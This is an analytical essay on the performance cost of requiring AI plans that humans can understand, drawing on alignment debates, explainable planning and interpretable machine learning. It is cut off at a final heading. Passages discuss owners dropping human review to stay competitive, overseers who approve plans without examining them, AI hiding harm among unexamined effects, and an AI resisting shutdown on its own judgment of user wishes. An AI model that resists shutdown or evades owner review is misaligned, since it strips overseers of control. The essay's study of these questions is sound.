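# Requiring AI Plans That People Can Understand: What It Costs and Whether the Cost Grows

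## What it means to require plans that people can understand

To plan, an artificial intelligence (AI) system searches through possible courses of action and proposes or carries out one that scores well on some measure of success. A plan may be a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing actions as events unfold. The system's owners can require it to act only on plans that they understand. This gives them a chance to catch a plan that is mistaken, or that serves a goal other than theirs, before it takes effect. It also leaves the AI fewer plans to choose from, and the best plan may not be among them. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much performance is lost this way and whether the loss will grow as AI becomes more capable.

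Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of building AI systems that try to do what people want), illustrates the choice with a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design for the machine and supports it with a physics argument that no one can follow. The owner can approve the design and wait to see whether it turns out well, or refuse it because nobody understands it. An owner who always refuses in such cases gives up a large class of designs for good. An overseer can also make the same refusal earlier, during training, by rewarding the AI only for steps that the overseer approves.

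### Measuring the loss

Write V(p) for the value to the owner of carrying out plan p, judged by what p would in fact bring about. The comprehension cost of a requirement is then:

*comprehension cost = max V(p) over all available plans − max V(p) over the available plans that meet the requirement*

The difference cannot be negative, because the second maximum is taken over a subset of the plans in the first. It is zero whenever one of the best plans meets the requirement. If a stricter requirement excludes every plan that a looser one excludes, and others too, the difference is at least as large under the stricter requirement.

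The formula compares the best plan with the best permitted plan, but an owner who drops the requirement gets the best plan only if the AI reliably proposes it. If the AI sometimes proposes harmful plans that nobody can recognise as harmful, dropping the requirement may leave the owner worse off. The comprehension cost then overstates what the owner loses by keeping the requirement.

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimates a closely related quantity in marketing, the "cost of explanation". The data cover 176,961 households from a trial in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount at random, and the task is to decide which customers should get the discount. Zhang compared the most profitable rule that a neural network could learn with the most profitable rule that a sales representative could state in one sentence of three clauses. The sentence had to be the whole rule.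 It earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the neural network's rule, but 38 cents more than treating every customer alike. The percentage is weak evidence about accelerators because it comes from one yes-or-no decision about one promotion in December 2003. The method is more useful there. Zhang shows that searching directly among sentence-length rules earns more than finding the best opaque rule and then simplifying it. Measuring the loss by simplifying an opaque plan will therefore tend to overestimate the comprehension cost.

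The time people spend reviewing plans is separate from comprehension cost. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* similarly separates performance lost relative to an unaligned system, effort and money spent on alignment, and delay before the system is ready for use. Comprehension cost is a form of lost performance. An owner can shorten review by hiring more reviewers, but that will not recover the best design if no reviewer could ever understand it. Review delays can also lower V(p) itself, as when a plan to buy land before a price rise loses its value while reviewers are still reading it.

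### What "understand" can require

An owner might ask for a plan they can predict beforehand. This is a severe demand for the accelerator, because a physicist who could foresee every part of the design could have drawn it up without the AI. Yet people can sometimes predict very complicated systems. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ordering a social media feed. Each participant studied a feed ordered by one hidden algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

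Participants predicted the algorithm most accurately when it applied a single familiar idea much as they would themselves. This held even when a large language model did the ranking, for example by scoring posts for the quality of their writing. When any of these conditions was not met, accuracy fell close to chance, even for algorithms that only counted certain words. So people can predict a system without knowing how it works, but a system's simplicity doesn't guarantee that they can predict it. The need for a system to apply ideas much as a person would is a problem for planning, because an AI that designs accelerators better than its owner can will add value by making choices the owner would not have made.

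A more common wish is to follow the reasons for a plan once someone has explained them. This is easy to confuse with being able to judge the plan, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, separated the two in a discussion beneath Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In Dai's terms a plan is *understandable* if a person comes to grasp its rationale in their own head. Help is allowed: another AI may answer the person's questions or give them lectures. A plan is *evaluable* if a person runs, or takes part in, a procedure that returns a score for how good the plan is, whether or not that person ends up grasping the whole rationale. An earlier version of the distinction, by the commenter riceissa, had turned on whether the person needed AI assistants. Dai made assistance a separate question. (Christiano replied that he does not use the two words in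 this way.)

Suppose twenty engineers each check one step of the argument for the accelerator, and a simulation covers the rest. Their verdicts add up to a score, but none of them could tell the owner why the design works. The plan is evaluable but not understandable to these people. Dai concedes that the distinction is less clear once the procedure involves other people, but he doesn't want to count as "understandable" anything like John Searle's Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. If everyone who grasps a plan's reasons can also score it, the understandable plans form a subset of the evaluable ones. Requiring plans to be evaluable then gives up no more value than requiring them to be understandable, and may give up far less.

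An owner might also ask to understand the model that produced the plan. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) observes that "interpretability" in machine learning generally means insight into a system's mechanisms, such that an expert who inspects them can understand its decisions. Such explanations may not help someone who does not know the underlying model and reasons from common sense. Engineers could trace every calculation in the network that designed the accelerator without helping its owner understand the magnets. Conversely, a ten-line computer program can be easy to read even if it came from a network that nobody can interpret.

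### Changing the plan or explaining it

An owner puzzled by a plan can get a different plan or an explanation. Researchers in automated planning, especially Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, have worked out both remedies in some detail. The group's book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses three measures of how well a person can make sense of a robot's behaviour. *Explicability* is how closely the behaviour matches what the person expects. *Legibility* is how clearly the behaviour reveals the robot's goal, and *predictability* is how easily the person can tell what comes next.

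Legibility requires a robot to reveal the least about its reasons, since an onlooker may learn where the robot is heading without learning why it goes that way. But a robot arm that swings wide to show which of two cups it is reaching for travels further than it needs to. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, tested legible planning on several standard planning problems and found that legibility generally reduced efficiency, by amounts that varied with the kind of problem.

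For explicability, the group starts from two models of the same task. The robot plans with one, and the person judges the plan with the other, which consists of their beliefs about the robot's abilities and surroundings. Where the models differ, the robot's optimal plan may look wasteful or senseless to the person. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot inside a collapsed building whose commander, outside, has a map from before the collapse. Rubble blocks the path that the commander expects the robot to take. The robot can clear a different passage, which takes more effort, and tell the commander about one change to the map. Or it can take an easier route that the collapse has opened, but then it must report three changes.

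Bending the plan towards the person's expectations goes by the name *explicable planning*. Keeping the plan and correcting the person's model until the plan makes sense in it is *model reconciliation*. Chakraborti and colleagues combine them in one rule. The planner looks for a plan π and an explanation E that together minimise

*|E| + α × (C(π) − C\*)*

where |E| is the number of corrections in the explanation, C(π) is the cost of the plan in the robot's model, and C\* is the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot must be able to carry out π, and π must be the best plan in the person's model after the corrections. The weight α says how many corrections it is worth making to save one unit of plan cost. At zero the planner cares only about keeping the explanation short; at high values it sticks to the cheapest plan and explains whatever it has to.

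Suppose a delivery robot's best route costs 10, the route its owner expects costs 12, and explaining the best route costs 1 in the same units. The robot should take the best route and explain it, because the total is 11. If the explanation cost 3, the total would be 13, and the robot should take the expected route instead. A compromise route that costs 10.5 and takes 0.25 to explain would beat both options, with a total of 10.75. The comprehension cost is 2 if the owner insists on a route that needs no explaining, and 0 if the owner will accept any route whose reasons they can follow once told. The 1 unit spent on explaining counts as effort, alongside review time.

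Chakraborti and colleagues found something similar in a study with 27 participants, who played the commander and judged routes on a series of maps. The robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that fitted the participant's own map cost 16 and needed none. Taken at face value, these figures put the comprehension cost at 10.5 for an owner who will hear no explanation, 3 for an owner who will hear one correction, and zero for an owner who will hear every correction the optimal plan needs. The ratios are rough because the averages come from different mixes of maps, with 124 cases for the optimal plans and only 25 and 40 for the other two kinds, but the direction is what the theory predicts.

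The theory also makes explanation look easy by assuming that the planner knows the person's model and that the person, once given the right facts, can reason as well as the planner. Under that assumption, a long enough explanation can always show the person that the best plan is best, so the comprehension cost of requiring that people can follow the reasons is zero by construction. The owner of the accelerator is missing several years of physics, a different sort of gap from three facts about a map. Even the participants in the study did not behave like ideal planners. About a third of the time, they asked for an explanation of a plan that was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring that rewarded caution and partly to the mental effort of checking a route, which they acknowledge their formula leaves out.

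Two papers from 2026 use the same framework. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes planning around human expectations as often giving up optimality for interpretability, which is the comprehension cost. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports evidence that people find model reconciliation a natural way to have a plan explained, but notes that the method handles only optimal plans. For hybrid systems, which mix discrete choices with continuous change (such as a vehicle that shifts gear while its speed varies), no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case. The explanation "this is the best plan, given these facts" is therefore often unavailable to both the AI and the owner.

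### Why the loss matters more to owners with rivals

An owner with no competitors could require plans they understand and accept slower progress. Christiano makes this point about AI risk as a whole, arguing that if everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could take their own land and resources, go slowly, and insist on understanding each step. But other people are not going slowly, and those who move faster tend to end up with a larger share of whatever is still unclaimed.

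The *strategy-stealing assumption*, which Christiano set out in 2019, holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those of the people around it, and flexible influence, like money, serves many different goals. The name comes from game theory. The humans don't need to spy on the unaligned AI, because their own AI finds the strategy by the same sort of search that the rival would use. If the assumption holds, and humans control 99% of resources to the unaligned AI's 1%, they can divide into 99 groups, each as well placed as the AI, and expect to keep their 99%.

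If the rival's best strategy is one no human could understand, owners who require their AI's plans to be understandable cannot use the analogous strategy, however good their AI is at finding it. The comprehension cost is how far they fall short as a result.

Companies face a small version of the temptation to drop the requirement. Zhang calculates that for a firm with 10 million customers, the 23 cents per customer come to $2.3 million a month. A fine under European privacy law would be about $20 million, so with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement, the expected fine is $2 million. The firm might reasonably decide to keep its opaque rule and risk the fine.

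How much a loss matters to a competitor also depends on whether it recurs. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and reinvest everything they earn. One's wealth grows at 10% a year, while the other, limited to plans people can understand, has a growth rate 7.5% lower, at 9.25%. After fifty years the first has about 1.4 times as much as the second. If the second had instead lost 7.5% once, at the start, and then grown at 10%, the first would have had about 1.08 times as much throughout. The fifty-year figure assumes that the yearly shortfall stays constant while the AI on both sides improves.

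## The view that the requirement costs a great deal and will cost more

In the comments on Christiano's essay on strategy stealing, Wei Dai raised the problem of "cryptic strategies". An unaligned AI might find a long-term strategy that people cannot observe or cannot understand. Dai later wrote that an AI limited to actions a human can understand can't "steal" a superhuman strategy. On this view, the comprehension cost is large wherever AI plans better than people do. It also grows as AI improves, because a better planner finds more good plans that people cannot follow.

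### Matching a strategy without understanding it

Christiano answered that the aligned AI would use "whatever procedure the unaligned AI originally used to find that strategy" rather than copy its rival. If a rival's search finds that some mineral will matter in thirty years, an equally good search on the owner's behalf should find that too.

Dai asked how this could work, since an unaligned AI plans for a long-term goal, whereas the aligned AI that Christiano had described serves its user's short-term wishes and has no such goal. Christiano replied that the aligned AI looks for a strategy that is good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than an AI told to find a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. If alignment succeeded, its search would learn the same facts about gaining influence as the unaligned AI's search does.

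Dai then asked about a user who doesn't realise that something is worth having, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. An AI that relies on this user to decide what to gather will lose to one that plans ahead at a superhuman level. Christiano thought the user needed only the general argument, because a user who expects the things others are gathering to prove more useful would want their own AI to gather them too.

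Dai answered with the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. The human player can see that the opponent is gaining better positions but still not know what to move. Their only chance of keeping up is to hand every decision to their own AI and let it play directly to win, regardless of how they would prefer to win. Dai saw this as a fundamental tension between competitiveness and *corrigibility*, an AI's readiness to accept correction from the people it works for. In this context, Dai took corrigibility to mean respecting the user's short-term preferences even when they are mistaken, for example because the user doesn't understand a subtle strategy.

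Christiano said that by short-term preferences he meant something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits", rather than an instruction to start a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were for one step in training and were never meant to exceed the overseer's abilities. The AI that people deploy would learn from a smarter AI, which would know everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. It would also serve the user's preferences *on reflection*, roughly what the user would want after thinking it through well. A user may want the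 AI to secure useful resources and keep them in control, even if they can't tell which resources will help them or whether they are still in control.

This leaves the owner very little to understand. They want to gain influence and keep control of it, and they accept in general terms that rivals are gathering useful things, but they do not have to follow the reasons for any particular plan. Christiano's reply therefore does not show that an AI limited to understandable plans could keep up, because the AI he describes has no such limit. Dai came to read him in much the same way, guessing that he wanted plans that could be evaluated with AI help. The remaining dispute is whether owners can keep control of an AI whose plans they do not understand.

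The exchange ended before they settled this. Dai pointed out that an AI might resist being switched off if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that people might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, for robustness. Dai added that the AI would have to learn the right way to reflect and whose reflection to model, neither of which was obviously easy. Christiano agreed that the AI must be trying to do the right thing, and said that this "seems like the main way that you are going to fail".

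Dai's one-line version of the argument also has a gap. A strategy can be superhuman because people could not have found it, or because they cannot follow it once they see it. Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016, startled Go professionals and was certainly hard to find. But a club chess player who would never find a grandmaster's five-move combination can often follow it when someone plays it out on the board. The comprehension cost depends on how many of the best plans are hard to follow even with help.

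### Predicting, checking and following a plan

Like the physicist who could foresee every part of the accelerator, an owner who accepts only plans they can predict exactly gives up all of the AI's advantage as a planner. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives a short proof for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the predicted move. The same reasoning applies to plans, so the loss grows exactly as fast as the AI's advantage.

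Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made an earlier version of this point about Kasparov himself. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines trying to guess the next move of Kasparov and of a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same move for both, because they can only pick the best move they see, but they could still expect Kasparov to win. A person can therefore have good grounds for relying on a planner without being able to foresee any step of the plan.

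Yudkowsky notes two limits to this. First, a person who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, so predictability does not reduce performance in a domain small enough for people to master. Second, an AI may be unpredictable because it searches among options that people find hard to think about, and still be less competent than they are overall, so an owner who cannot understand a plan has learned little about whether it is better than their own.

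Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) extends the argument from predicting plans to checking them. It considers using artificial general intelligence (AGI) to perform what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that people cannot perform such an act unaided today, so the AI's plan must exploit facts about the world that they do not know. The plan's effects also pass through a huge and partly unknown environment before anyone sees the outcome. He concludes that people cannot work out from their own knowledge what the plan will do, and that an AI whose plans they could check completely beforehand would be "much weaker than humans in that domain".

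Yudkowsky's standard here requires people to understand *all* the effects of a plan. Few human plans would meet it. The people who approve a bridge can't foresee everything that will follow from building it, though its engineers can explain why it will stand. Yudkowsky is this strict because an AI that means harm could hide the harm among effects that nobody examined. He compares the task to vouching for a human as smart as yourself who is trying to fool you. His argument makes the comprehension cost enormous for an owner who must rule out every trick before acting. It applies much less to an owner who has other grounds for trusting the AI and wants to know why a plan should work.

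Yudkowsky's best-known example is closer to that second owner's situation. He writes that people in the thirteenth century who were shown the correct design of an air conditioner still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of. He had used almost the same example in 2015, set in the eleventh century, but there he specified that the inventor shows the sketch without running the machine "or explaining how it worked". That qualification matters a great deal, because a patient visitor could explain the main reason the room gets cold while leaving out most of thermodynamics. The visitor could wet someone's hand, let them feel it cool as the water dries, and tell them that the machine dries a liquid indoors and turns it back into liquid outdoors.

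The lesson could be too long if a plan rests on hundreds of unfamiliar facts instead of two or three. It could also be false without the person noticing, since someone who doesn't know the physics can't easily tell good physics from bad. A medieval householder could check the lesson by switching the machine on and waiting, but Yudkowsky worries mainly about plans for which a failed trial would kill everyone.

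### Whether the plan is opaque, or only the model

Another argument starts from how AI systems work internally. Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), relies on what he calls *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run through its steps. A planet's orbit is reducible to a good approximation, because a formula gives the planet's position a century from now without calculating its positions in between. Wolfram has long argued that even very simple programs can be irreducible.

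Wolfram trained minimal stand-ins for neural networks by making small random changes to them. Pictures of what the trained systems did looked complicated even when the task was simple. He concludes that training finds a computation that happens to work, rather than building a solution from parts that each have a purpose, much as one might build a wall from stones found lying around instead of bricks made to a pattern. Requiring systems to be understandable would exclude irreducible computation, and he thinks the successes of machine learning would then be unlikely. People can still hope for what he calls pockets of reducibility, regularities that allow a simpler description of part of a system, as the gas laws describe a gas without following its molecules. He isn't sure that the pockets in neural networks will concern anything people care about.

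The conclusion is about requiring the model to be understandable. There may be no better explanation for why one stone in Wolfram's wall sits next to another than that they fitted, but a mason can still explain why the wall stands. Similarly, an irreducible search could produce an accelerator design that physicists can follow. Wolfram's experiments are also weaker evidence about the comprehension cost than they first appear, because they show what training finds when nobody asks it for anything understandable. Measuring the cost requires searching among understandable solutions directly, as Zhang did with sentence-length marketing rules. Wolfram says that, before the experiments, reducible solutions might have turned out to be enough. He also says that a typical task has many programs that do more or less the right thing, and a larger number of such programs makes it more likely that people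 could understand one of them.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than Wolfram, arguing by contradiction. Suppose someone could fully explain a large language model (LLM) by writing human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of AI that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. But expert systems proved much weaker than language models. The rules therefore cannot capture everything the model does, and what they leave out must be what makes it better than an expert system.

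The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The step from rules to expert systems counts any set of readable rules as one, while the appeal to history covers only the rule sets that engineers managed to write. The failure of those rule sets shows that asking specialists for their rules is a poor way to capture what they know, but it does not show that no better set exists. A set that described a language model's behaviour on every input would by definition perform as well as the model.

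Cheng replies that the obstacle is structure, not quantity. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. Cheng holds that no list of separate rules can capture quantities that continuously affect one another. But a language model runs on a digital computer, which executes a finite list of discrete instructions on numbers of limited precision. A complete set of rules for the model therefore exists, but it is far too long for anyone to read. So the obstacle is quantity, and several theorems about the length of explanations address it.

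Even if the proof worked, it would concern a model's behaviour on all inputs, while an owner deciding about a plan usually has one output to consider. Cook Ding cannot write down how he moves his wrist, but he can tell an onlooker that he cuts through the gaps between the bones because bone blunts the knife. Cheng allows for this kind of partial understanding, and values interpretability research because it uncovers local causes and narrows dangerous blind spots. For safety, Cheng would rather restrict what a model is allowed to do than rely on its good intentions.

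The model's opacity carries over to the plan in one situation, when the plan is a rule for choosing actions and the network is the only statement of that rule. If an AI proposes to run a power grid by letting its network make thousands of adjustments a minute, the owner has no plan to study apart from the network. They may understand why the grid needs constant adjustment but not why the network makes the adjustments it does. Wolfram's argument applies to such plans to the extent that good control requires irreducible computation. It is much weaker for a design or a schedule that people can read without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

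### The cost of waiting for approval

Even if people could understand every plan given enough time, they might still lose to rivals who don't wait. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. A *tool AI*, such as a map service that suggests routes, only answers questions, and people decide whether to act on the answers. An *agent AI* acts on its own. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools economically and be more intelligent.

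The economic argument is that the faster an AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human check. It rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a person and an AI each spend one second on a financial trade. Removing the person makes trading twice as fast. If the AI then becomes ten times faster, a trade takes 1.1 seconds with the person and 0.1 seconds without, so removing the person makes trading eleven times as fast.

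Of the arguments for a growing cost, the one about delay depends least on guesses about what people can understand. But delay matters only where speed does. A one-second delay may lose a trader the whole profit, while the builders of a particle accelerator could spend a month studying the design and barely notice.

Review can also make decisions worse. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among the moves they suggested. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also cites signs that the pressure of work was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions without properly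 examining them. When that happens, the requirement formally remains in place but no longer ensures that people understand the plans.

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering. The best agent must therefore do at least as well as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. This proof has the same form as the proof that comprehension cost cannot be negative, and neither shows how large the difference is. To show that the agent's advantage can be large, Gwern cites cases in which a system learns faster by choosing what to look at next. A clinical trial that adjusts as results come in, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Requiring an owner to approve every such choice would greatly slow the AI's learning. But an owner can let the AI decide what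 to study and how long to think, and ask to understand only the resulting plan.

The commercial pressure that Gwern predicted is now evident. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. Customers who want an AI to act for them may still care about its reasons, but they are clearly willing to let it take many steps they never review.

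The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a broader version of the worry in a July 2025 talk about how good values might lose out in competition. He said the strategy-stealing assumption could fail if less reflective or less cautious agents have an advantage, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, an agent might adopt a strategy that causes a great deal of suffering because it never stops to think about something it would object to if it did. An owner who insists on understanding each plan before acting has chosen to be the more reflective competitor. Carlsmith did not estimate how large the advantage would be, and he worried more about agents that value nothing except growth.

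Owners who hold most of the world's resources could also stop reckless rivals instead of keeping pace with them. Christiano writes at the end of his essay that a majority can simply prevent a minority from doing something harmful. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would probably need some limits on competition, but the amount of central control it might take to enforce them frightens him.

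## The view that understandable methods give up little

The arguments that we lose a lot by requiring plans people can understand depend on the claim that people cannot follow most of the best plans. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes a similar claim about the models that institutions use to make predictions. She calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with columns that make sense to a person, such as age or number of previous arrests. She finds that a short list of if-then rules often predicts about as well as a neural network on such data, if someone has prepared the data carefully.

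Rudin wants people to be able to read the whole model, rather than a separate explanation of it. That is a strict requirement, but a person can follow every step of a rule without learning why the rule works.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its formula is secret. She compares it with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, the rules have about the same rates of false positives and false negatives as COMPAS.

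The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes people could understand it if the company published it. She has better evidence from standard machine learning methods, which could build complicated models but predicted rearrest about as accurately as interpretable methods did. This held for many types of crime and many definitions of rearrest.

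Rudin thinks that people often see a trade-off because they search badly for simple models. Older algorithms add one condition at a time and may use 200 where five would do. CORELS looks for the list of rules *f* that minimises

*share of cases that f gets wrong + λ × number of rules in f*

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for Broward County in under a minute, using theorems that rule out most of the possible lists. Like Zhang's search among one-sentence marketing rules, CORELS searches directly for a good simple rule instead of simplifying a complicated one. Rudin concedes that this takes more computing and expertise than training an opaque model, which means more effort rather than worse performance.

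### Finding errors by reading the model

Rudin also argues that people improve models they can read. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, inspection reports and accounting records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, and trying again. Their most accurate models used a small number of meaningful variables. A comparison on fixed data would have missed these gains because it doesn't include the step where people use what they learn from one model to improve the next.

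An opaque model's advantage on a fixed test can also disappear in use. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images. The word described the X-ray machine, so the network could have become much less accurate if a hospital changed its equipment. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the usual view that highly expressive models often perform well by exploiting correlations that people find hard to interpret, but add that these correlations may not hold when conditions change. Some of the accuracy an owner gives up by insisting on a readable model would therefore not have lasted.

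People can get some of these benefits from opaque models too. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics project in which researchers traced which training demonstrations were harming a robot's performance. After removing them, the researchers achieved the best results yet reported while using only 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues also say that such successes are a small part of the research. Changing a language model's instructions or training it further often steers its behaviour better than methods based on understanding its internals.

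### Why a simple model often exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a mathematical reason to expect good simple models. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. For a collection of models F, the *Rashomon set* is

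*{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }*

where L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a small margin, such as one percentage point. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all the models in F that belong to this set.

Suppose a water company has 100,000 possible models for predicting which pumps will fail, and 500 of them are short enough to print on a card. If the Rashomon set contains 1% of all the models, and the short models are scattered at random among the rest, the chance that the set includes at least one short model is about 99.3%. If the set contains only ten models, the chance is about 5%.

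Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random scattering is artificial. All the short models might be bad for the same reason, as they would be at recognising faces. A more realistic version of the argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. If both hold, a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model. These assumptions are plausible when failures become steadily more common as pumps age, but less plausible when a tiny difference in the situation changes the right answer completely.

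An owner can look for signs of a large Rashomon set without measuring it. If several quite different methods reach about the same accuracy, the set may well be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues also fitted increasingly complex models to 52 public data sets. In every case, the best model's training error fell at first, while the share of good models grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the share shrank.

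Random noise in the outcomes enlarges the Rashomon set. If pump failure depended only on what the water company records, its best complex model might be wrong for 4% of pumps and its best card-sized checklist for 9%. With a margin of three percentage points, the checklist would be outside the set. But if accidents and careless repairs reversed the outcome for 30% of pumps at random, a model whose error was *e* would have an error of 0.3 + 0.4*e*. It would be wrong when its prediction would have been right but the outcome was reversed, and when its prediction would have been wrong and the outcome was not reversed. The complex model would then be wrong 31.6% of the time and the checklist 33.6%. The gap would fall from five points to two, putting the checklist in the set.

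*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a second effect, which occurs when data are limited. Random outcomes make each model's measured error more variable, so a flexible model is more likely to fit chance patterns in its training data and do worse on new cases. An analyst who tests the model on held-out data sees this and switches to a simpler class of models, such as decision trees with fewer questions. In that class, a larger share of the models are nearly as accurate as the best one, so an even simpler model is more likely to be accurate enough.

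The experiments largely support this. When the researchers added random errors to the outcomes in four data sets, the best-performing tree had fewer questions. When they added noise to twelve data sets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. Data sets that were initially clean had fewer near-best trees than noisy ones. Semenova and colleagues admit that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these rather than on tight mathematical bounds.

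### AlphaEvolve's search among readable programs

Rashomon sets concern prediction, whereas *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better ways of doing things by writing computer programs. A user supplies a working program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve runs, scores and stores each new version. The better versions become the starting points for more changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

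Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, then

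*score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)*

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would take 10% of the processor and 80% of the memory scores about −9. The last two terms penalise imbalance, so the formula avoids using up one resource while leaving the other idle. An engineer can see that much by reading it. Why these exact terms suit Google's jobs is harder to see, and for that the engineers relied on tests.

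The formula beat the existing rule in a simulator, on workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search. Google then introduced it everywhere, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. The formula had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system.

Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose the formula over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The formula performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no scores for the neural policy, so the size of the difference is unknown. A large enough network could in principle imitate the formula and do at least as well, but owners can choose only among the plans their searches find, and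 a search limited to short programs can find a better plan than a search without that limit.

AlphaEvolve has since produced more results of this kind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system refined the rules for reorganising stored data in the company's Spanner database, which reduced the extra data it writes by 20%. The system also improved a logistics company's delivery routes by 10.4% over a heavily optimised earlier solution. Both gains are measured against existing methods, so they do not show how an opaque policy would have done on the same problems.

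AlphaEvolve also does not guarantee that people will understand what it finds. Its programs can run to hundreds of lines, and it favours simple ones only if the user asks it to. In one of the 2026 examples, it improved a neural network for managing power grids, but the network still produced the solutions. In another, Google built a circuit into its chips that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "counterintuitive".

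People may also have to work hard to tell the system what they want. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had failed to state. AlphaEvolve reliably gave valid solutions only after that work.

### Readable policies in reinforcement learning

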